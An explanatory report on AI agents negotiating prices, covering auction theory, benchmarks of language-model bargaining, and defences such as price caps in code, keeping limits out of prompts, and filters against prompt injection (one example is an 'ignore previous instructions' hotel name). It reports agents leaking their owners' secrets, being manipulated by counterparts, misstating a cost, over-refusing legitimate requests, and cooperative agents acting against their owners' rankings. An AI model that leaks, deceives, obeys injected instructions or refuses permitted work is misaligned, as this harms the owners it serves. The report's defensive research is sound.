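The results also depend on what bidders know about the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller's own cost is private, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction still can be.

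Cryptography can get around the trilemma, though it adds an extra round of messages. Each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of its bid, which fixes the number without revealing it, and unscrambles it once all the bids are in. The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of €99 after seeing one of €100. It could still plant several fake bids in advance and reveal only the profitable one, so bidders have to leave a deposit that they lose if they don't reveal their bids. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), researchers have proved that auctions of this kind can be revenue-maximising, strategy-proof and credible at once for certain distributions of values.

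### Two parties and no perfect mechanism

When the café bargains with a single dealer, no rival bids exist to set the price. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this situation no mechanism can have all the properties a designer would want. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item, and it has these conditions:

- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each is known only to its owner.
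- Each can take any value within some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties care only about their average gain.
- Each party expects, knowing its own value, to do at least as well as by staying away.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no equilibrium of any bargaining game guarantees a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Better messages, faster agents or cleverer probes can't change this as long as both sides act in their own interest.

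Trying to copy the second-price auction shows why. The mechanism can make honesty the café's best strategy, whatever the dealer reports, by charging it the dealer's limit of €600. It can do the same for the dealer by paying it the café's limit of €900. Each side then gains €300, but the trade creates only €300 in total, so somebody has to put in another €300. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this subsidy averages 1/6 per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

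The condition about intervals matters. If everyone knows that dealers' limits are below €700 and cafés' limits are above it, a fixed price of €700 works every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and the rule "trade at 2 if both agree" produces every worthwhile trade. The rule fails once the values in between become even slightly possible.

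#### The double auction

The amount of surplus lost this way depends on the mechanism. In a double auction that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in the early 1980s, the buyer and seller name their prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

Suppose the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, wherever a trade is possible, the buyer bids $b$ and the seller asks $a$:

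$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad a = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The buyer's bid is a best response to the seller's asks, which are spread evenly upwards from 1/4. A slightly higher bid wins a few more trades, each worth $v - b$ to the buyer. It also raises the price by half the increase in every trade the buyer would have made anyway, and the number of such trades is proportional to $b - \tfrac{1}{4}$. The two effects balance when $v - b = \tfrac{1}{2}(b - \tfrac{1}{4})$, which gives the formula for $b$.

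The two sides trade only if $b \ge a$, which requires $v - c \ge \tfrac{1}{4}$. Suppose one unit stands for €1,000. A café that will pay at most €900 bids €683, a dealer that will accept no less than €600 asks €650, and they trade at €667. If the café's maximum is €700 and the dealer's minimum is €500, the café bids €550 and the dealer asks €583, so they miss a trade that would have gained them €200 in total.

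The expected surplus is the average gap between value and cost, counting only gaps of at least 1/4. Since a gap of $d$ has density $1 - d$,

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141$$

If every worthwhile trade took place, the integral would start at 0 and equal 1/6, or about 0.167. The two sides miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the surplus, because the trades they miss have smaller gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules would do better for these uniformly distributed values. Crawford (2015) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that the double auction falls short of the best mechanism for most other distributions.

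Crawford also considers traders that don't reason their way to equilibrium. A naive trader expects the other side to name a random price, and shades its own price too much. Two such traders need a gap of 1/2 to trade. Traders that expect to meet a naive one are more careful and need a gap of only 1/6. This beats the theoretical limit because they act on mistaken beliefs.

| How the parties trade | Gap needed | Chance of a trade | Share of possible surplus |
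|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | None | 50% | 100% |
| Both expect a naive counterpart | 1/6 | 35% | 93% |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| Both naive | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Through a broker that maximises its own profit | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |

The last row, from Myerson and Satterthwaite, shows the risk of letting a marketplace write its own rules. A broker that both sides have to use earns the most by blocking trades worth half of the possible surplus. It also takes a share of the trades it allows. If the café's limit is €900 and the dealer's is €200, the trade goes through, and the broker charges the café €700, pays the dealer €400 and keeps €300.

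#### When probing still pays

The revelation principle guarantees a truthful version of the double auction. Both sides report their limits, and if these are at least €250 apart, they trade. To get the price, the two limits and €500 are added together and divided by three. This mechanism is incentive compatible only for an agent that knows nothing about the other side beyond the general odds. A café that truthfully reports its limit of €900 pays €667 to a dealer with a limit of €600. If the café has learned the dealer's limit in advance, it can report €850 and still buy the machine, for €650. Agents can therefore gain from learning a counterpart's limit even in a mechanism that economists call truthful.

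A price set by an outsider removes that advantage. If a marketplace fixes the price at €500 and each side can only accept or refuse, neither gains anything from knowing the other's limit. With uniform values, this price produces 75% of the possible surplus, compared with 84% for the double auction. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, within broad classes of rules, only fixed prices (or a random choice among them) meet three conditions: honesty is each side's best choice whatever the other does, nobody loses, and no money enters or leaves. The marketplace still has to know roughly what buyers will pay and sellers will accept, or its price may suit almost nobody.

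Liu and colleagues also settled the worst case for the general problem. For any independent distributions of the two values with a finite expected surplus, the best mechanism secures at least half of the surplus possible with perfect information, and in some cases it can't do noticeably better. Earlier work had placed this worst case between 32% and 74%. The result concerns the best mechanism for each pair of distributions, so a designer that misjudges the distributions may do worse.

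### When agents see each other's values

A market could also publish everyone's limits. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem wouldn't apply then, because it depends on private information. Erdogan and colleagues tested how language models behave when limits are public. Ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7, traded with copies of themselves in three settings: exchanges of several goods, haggling over one item, and a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. All the agents were told to maximise their own gains.

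Disclosure had three levels. At the lowest, each agent received only its own values. At the coarse level, it also received a summary, such as a ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost, or whether a profitable price existed. At the full level, it received the exact figures.

In the auctions, exact figures made nine of the ten models do worse than rankings alone. These are the shares of the possible surplus that five of them achieved over 30 markets:

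| Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents' prices still matched buyers and sellers who could have produced over 99% of the surplus. But sellers asked for more above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all but one. If a buyer with a value of 90 and a seller with a cost of 30 both know there is 60 to share, the seller may ask for 80 and the buyer offer 40. Each agent could submit only one price, so such a pair could not try again. The damage was worst in markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide margin. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, all six combinations also did worse with exact values.

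The other settings gave mixed results. In haggling with up to four messages, exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the deals became much less even. On a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a split of 94 to 6 scores about 0.23, its average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, seven of the ten models did better overall with exact values. In exchanges of two goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible surplus from 97.7% to 90.8% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten goods, where good trades are harder to find, nine models benefited.

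In a small test with six markets, longer conversations partly made up for limited disclosure. Eight of the ten models benefited more from them when they knew only their own values than when they knew everything. Between two and twelve messages, GPT-5.1's share rose by 31 percentage points when it knew only its own values and by 3 points when it knew everything. An agent that can ask questions may therefore need less information from the market.

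The models ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers supplied only true figures. Real counterparts would have to disclose their own limits, and they might misstate them. In one transcript, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25, and the talks failed although a profitable price existed.

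In a further test with four models, a language model acting as mediator saw the values and proposed a deal that both sides could accept or refuse. With exact values, the mediator achieved nearly all of the surplus, while agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. This suggests giving exact values to a neutral party and keeping them from the negotiators. But the mediator in the test received true values, and agents that had to report their own would have a reason to misreport them.

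### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptography and special hardware can let an agent prove part of what it knows. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes such proofs for agents that need to show they meet a requirement without giving the details. In secure computation, several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs private. Trusted hardware runs a program in a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran.

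| Method | What the café or dealer could prove | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The café's bank has certified a balance of at least €700 | How much the café is willing to pay |
| Secure computation | The two reported limits leave room for a deal | Whether either report is true |
| Attestation by trusted hardware | The dealer's agent ran a particular pricing program on stated data | Whether the data are true, the program is fair and the chip is secure |

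A private calculation can become a probe. Suppose the café and the dealer use secure computation to learn only whether their limits overlap. If the café can repeat the calculation with different reports, it can find the dealer's limit by the same halving search that works on a copy of an agent. To prevent this, the protocol has to cap the number of attempts or bind each side to its report. Keeping the reports secret also doesn't ensure that either side reports honestly, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem still applies.

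Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models what attestation can do for trade between two such agents. The seller's agent estimates what the item is worth to the buyer and promises to leave the buyer a share $\eta$ of that estimate. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and insists on keeping a share $\sigma$. With estimates $m^S$ and $m^B$, they trade only if

$$(1-\eta)\,m^S \le (1-\sigma)\,m^B$$

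Both sides can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to agree. Suppose an espresso machine will turn out to be worth either €300 or €900 to the café, with equal odds, and both sides use a share of 20%. The dealer has sales data that predict the outcome correctly 78% of the time, and the café has its own forecast, which is right 72% of the time (accuracies from one of Xie's examples). The dealer's data point to €900, and the café's forecast points to €300.

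| What the two sides know | Dealer's price | Most the café will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own forecast | €614 | €374 |
| The dealer has proved its forecast | €614 | €518 |
| Both have proved their forecasts | €518 | €518 |

If the dealer proves only that it followed its 20% rule, nothing in the first row changes. Xie calls such proof execution evidence and distinguishes it from signal evidence, which reveals what the seller's agent learned about the item's value. Signal evidence raises the café's estimate, but here the deal also requires the café to share its bad news. Execution evidence helps with a different worry, that the dealer promised restraint and then charged the most its data suggested the café would pay.

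Proof of the rule can also change the instructions that principals give. In another of Xie's numerical examples, a seller prices flexibly when it can't prove restraint, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the estimated value. When the seller can prove restraint, it keeps to the lower price, the buyer demands only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example isn't evidence of how often it would.

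Evidence that an item is valuable can justify a higher price without producing any additional trade, so more proof isn't always better for the buyer. A seller has a strong incentive to pay for this kind of evidence, but less incentive to pay for proof of restraint if most of the benefit goes to the buyer, who no longer has to check each offer. Xie concludes that sellers may provide too little verification in some markets and too much in others.

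A claim about a price may also need separate proofs of what the principal authorised, which data the agent used and which program produced the offer. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of the three, so if each covers 90% of what matters, together they cover only 73%. Even complete coverage would not show what the machine is worth to the café or whether 20% is a fair share.

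## What protects an agent and its owner?

Even if a café can't choose the rules of its market, it can decide how to build its own agent, and the law gives it some protection. The simplest defences prevent clear losses but do much less to stop a well-informed dealer from taking most of the surplus.

### A price limit in code

Language models don't reliably keep to a budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, although its owner wanted to spend $500.

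An ordinary program can prevent this. It sits between the language model and the ordering system and blocks any price above the owner's limit, whatever the seller has talked the model into. For the espresso machine, where the café's limit is €900 and the dealer's is €600, it works like this:

| Price the model agrees to | What the program does | Café's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| €700 | Allows it | €200 |
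| €899 | Allows it | €1 |
| €950 | Blocks it | €0 instead of −€50 |

In the second row, the program works perfectly, but the café still loses almost all of the €300 to a dealer that has learned its limit.

A lower cap protects some of the surplus but rules out some deals. Suppose the dealer always charges exactly the cap, and the dealer's own limit is equally likely to be anywhere from €600 to €900. With a cap of €900, the café gains nothing. The best cap is €750, which earns the café €75 on average but misses half of the worthwhile deals.

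The owner can also set two thresholds. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested this arrangement with 17 open-weight models. The agent could accept good offers without asking, had to ask the owner about middling ones, and could never go beyond the worst acceptable price. In 30% of situations the owner tightened that price during the talks, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. A program that checks prices therefore has to read the current limit each time. Liu tried such a program on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The program removed nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it didn't control what the model told the other side because it didn't read the messages.

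### Keeping the limit from the model

Revealing the owner's limit can hurt the owner as much as agreeing to a bad deal. Liu had a simple rule-based agent play the same negotiations with and without one extra sentence stating its owner's limit. The agent won an average of 70% of the available surplus without the sentence and none with it. The counterpart in this test always offers exactly the disclosed limit and stays there, which is harsher than how current language models behave. The 17 tested models stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one stated it more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. In one case, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best of them, told an internet provider that its client needed at least $145, and received $145.

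The safest fix is to keep the owner's limit out of the model's prompt. A separate program stores the €900 figure and returns only whether the model may accept a given offer. No trick question or prompt injection can then make the model repeat the figure. But the model can't work out whether Friday delivery is worth another €30 to its owner, so the separate program has to do more of the bargaining. The pattern of offers and refusals can still reveal the limit, and Liu's benchmark doesn't score this leak.

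Telling the model to keep a secret works less well. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, with and without a list of facts to withhold. The list reduced the share of private facts that leaked from 35.1% to 25.0% for GPT-5, and from 56.0% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these leaks were hints, not full disclosures. The test is also hard because, as *PiSAs* (2026) points out, each scenario is solvable once the agents reveal their private facts, so withholding them is meant to block agreement.

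Caution can make an agent less useful to its owner. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on protecting an owner's secrets while still doing what the owner asked. Three of them leaked in only 3% of cases but refused legitimate requests in 67%. Nine others leaked in 12% and refused in 14%. Better instructions and extra training reduced one failure only by increasing the other. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents.) When Liu gave Li and Shi's instructions to Qwen3.5-9B, the model committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%.

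### Filtering both directions

A filter outside the model may avoid this trade-off. The main evidence comes from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a benchmark in which an assistant arranges travel, insurance or a home purchase with an outside agent that has a hidden aim. The 864 attacks look like normal business. In one, an estate agent asks about a client's retirement plans, supposedly to find a house that suits an active life. In another, the outside agent suggests cancelling a fertility appointment to make house-hunting less stressful. Across seven models from 2025, attempts to obtain private data succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, and attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions succeeded in 2% to 60%.

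Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put two filters around the assistant. The first turns every incoming message into entries on a fixed form, such as the price per night. A conventional program checks the entries and discards everything else, and it replaces names with codes, so that a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" becomes "hotel_3". The second filter removes detail from the owner's data before the assistant sees it, for example by turning a home address into "the Paris area". These are the results for attacks on private data in the travel tasks:

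| Model | Successful attacks, without filters | With filters | Parts of the task covered, without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 9.2% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 7.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 96.2% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a point of task coverage, and that drop could be due to chance. Averaged over all three domains, GPT-5's leak rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2%, and the success rate of manipulation from 60.4% to 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked in 16.8% of attacks.

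The two filters serve different purposes. The form alone cut the success rate of manipulation against GPT-5 in the travel tasks from 55.3% to 1.1%. With either filter alone, at least a fifth of the attacks on private data still succeeded.

Task coverage measures whether a travel plan includes everything the owner asked for, not what the owner paid, so these figures don't show that the filters would get the café a better price. A form also stops persuasion more reliably than it stops lies. If it has a field for competing offers, a dealer can enter a made-up offer.

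### Making probes slow or unreliable

The dealer's agent needs protection too, since nine enquiries can be enough for a buyer to find its lowest price within a €300 range. If the agent answers only three enquiries per customer, the buyer can narrow the range to about €38. But a buyer with three accounts has nine enquiries again, so the limit works only if each new account requires something such as a deposit or a check of the company register. Honest customers then face the same requirement, and some will buy elsewhere.

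The agent can also randomise its replies. In the first example of Bayes' rule, an answer of €850 raised the probability of an €800 limit from 50% to 75%, because a dealer with that limit gave it 90% of the time and one with a €600 limit gave it 30% of the time. If the agent instead picks half of its replies by tossing a coin between €850 and some other answer, the rates become 70% and 40%, and the probability rises only to 64%. However, the dealer then sometimes gives an answer that suits its own plans less well. A buyer that collects 50 fresh replies can still tell the two dealers apart about 99% of the time, so the agent also needs to cap the number of enquiries.

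Detecting probers is hard because a probe usually looks like an ordinary bid. Suppose 10 of a shop's 1,000 customers are probing, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest customers. It flags nine probers and about 50 honest customers. If the shop turns away everyone flagged, most of them will be people who wanted to buy something.

A related defence is to notice when a source is lying. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports. Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% even as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A café that hears from only one dealer can't detect lies this way because it has no other reports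 to compare.

### Testing against an opponent that adapts

The lying scout in that experiment followed a script. A real supplier could tell the truth about small orders and lie only about a large one.

Fixed tests can make a defence look better than it is. In Liu's benchmark, a scripted false deadline raised the rate of breaches by one percentage point and an invented rule didn't raise it at all, while an instruction hidden in the counterpart's message raised it by 16 points. But when Wang and colleagues let an opponent search for tactics that made money, the ones it found included false urgency and invented rules. The models and games were different, so the comparison is loose, but Liu's result shows only that those particular deadline and rule scripts failed.

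Abdelnabi and colleagues give the underlying reason, which is that an attacker needs to find only one wording of a manipulation that the detector misses. If a filter blocks 99% of attack messages, an opponent that can try 200 independent variants has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. It can try them cheaply on a rented copy of the model. A fixed form is a stronger defence because rewording a message doesn't add a field to the form. But the results above come from ConVerse's existing attack goals, and an opponent that knew the form would concentrate on the fields it can fill in.

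A fair test of a defence therefore gives the opponent a description of the defence, lets the opponent search again and measures how much profit it can still make. In Wang and colleagues' study, the targets wrote rules after losing, and those rules passed only a preliminary test of this kind.

### Bargaining, bluffing and fraud

US and English law allow much of the behaviour described so far. A negotiator doesn't have to reveal its limit, and it can make low offers purely to see the response. But a false statement of an important fact can let the other side cancel the contract and, if the falsehood was deliberate, sue for fraud.

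| What the dealer's agent does | Likely treatment in US law |
|---|---|
| Refuses €650 to see whether the café comes back | Hard bargaining |
| Says it can't go below €800 when it would take €600 | Usually a tolerated bluff |
| Invents a rival bid of €800 | Misrepresentation, possibly fraud |
| Hides an instruction that makes the café's agent reveal its limit | Unsettled, though computer-misuse law may apply |

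The distinction between the second and third rows is old. In *Kabatchnik v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for inventing a rival offer. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie about material facts, but under an official comment, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material. French law is generally stricter, requiring good faith in negotiations and disclosure of decisive information, though the duty to disclose doesn't cover estimates of what the goods are worth.

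Financial markets have a special rule against spoofing, which US futures law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2015, the trader Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under it. His programs placed small orders that he wanted to fill and large ones on the other side of the market. The large orders moved the price, and the programs cancelled them a fraction of a second later. An order that a trader is willing to have filled isn't spoofing, even if its main purpose is to gain information. The traders who placed the small exploratory orders that Clark-Joseph studied in the futures market, for example, let them go through and lost money on them.

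To convict a trader of spoofing, a prosecutor must prove intent. At Coscia's trial, the programmer who wrote the software testified about what Coscia had asked for. If an agent learned from profit alone to place orders and cancel them, there would be no such instructions, so a prosecutor would have to find intent elsewhere, perhaps in an owner who saw the pattern and let it continue.

### Deceiving a machine

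Rules against deception usually protect people, and it isn't always clear whether they apply when only a person's software is deceived. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems whose deceptive techniques materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. On a narrow reading, the ban doesn't cover a dealer's system that fools the café's agent, because no person made the decision. On a broader reading it could, because the owner decided to delegate and the deception undermined that decision. Even then, overpaying by €200 for an espresso machine would probably not be significant harm.

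Consumer law has a similar gap. The test under the EU rules on unfair commercial practices is how a practice affects the average consumer, and the US Federal Trade Commission considers whether it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. Neither set of rules was written for businesses such as the café. If a household's agent acts on a false claim about a discount, a regulator can argue that the claim would have misled the household too. That argument is weaker for an instruction in invisible text, because a person would never have seen it on the page.

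Criminal law sometimes covers the deception of machines. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a system or device that responds to communications, even if no human is involved. Germany introduced a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986 because its ordinary fraud offence requires that a human be deceived.

### Who is bound by the deal?

An agent's owner is usually bound by the contracts the agent makes. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

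Under the model law, a party also can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. If a dealer's hidden instruction made the café's agent agree to pay €5,000 for the machine, the dealer could hardly rely on the deal. But if the agent revealed its limit and agreed to €890, the price is not surprising, and the café has to pay.

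In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on a trading program that had sold coins at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price.

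An owner usually can't escape a contract by citing a limit the counterpart didn't know about. The owner could disclose the limit, but announcing that an agent can spend only up to €900 would let the counterpart take the surplus. A café with that limit can instead announce a higher figure, such as €1,500, as the most its agent may ever commit, and enforce the €900 limit privately in code.

### Does an agent owe its counterpart honesty?

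One position, taken by Riedl and Desai (2025) in *AI Agents and the Law*, is that an agent owes loyalty only to its principal, within the law. They argue that an agent fails its principal if a platform has told it to favour certain sellers, or if its developer's idea of harmlessness deprives the principal of a benefit. The principal knows what to expect from an agent loyal only to them, and the counterpart can bring its own agent.

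On the other view, an agent must also be honest with its counterpart. Counterparts are often credulous and unequal in skill, and one model may conduct millions of negotiations, so a habit of misleading people would do more damage than one dishonest dealer. Anthropic notes that agents enter markets without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to, both of which normally help keep people honest. Liu's list of duties, drawn from US agency law, includes making no false factual claims on the owner's behalf, but Liu's published results don't measure false claims to the counterpart.

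Since both positions rule out fraud, they differ mainly over lawful deception, such as saying "I can't go below €800" when the agent would accept €600. An honest agent can still keep its owner's limit secret by declining to name it. Fairness is an additional requirement, because it can require an agent to accept less than it could get.

Anthropic appears to be looking for a position between pure loyalty and fairness. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that the company has asked law firms how lawyers advance a client's interests while still respecting a reasonable outcome. According to people familiar with the work, the company is also considering how often an agent should check with its owner, and how suspicious the agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea is for the user to sign a document, like a power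 of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

The company's book exchange gives a rough idea of how much owners lose when their agents consider others. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the cooperative agents deliberately took books that their owners had ranked lower, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). Under the first position, that is a breach of loyalty unless the owner agreed to it. The experiment tested generosity among colleagues, not honesty between strangers, so how much an honesty rule would disadvantage owners in a real market is still unknown.
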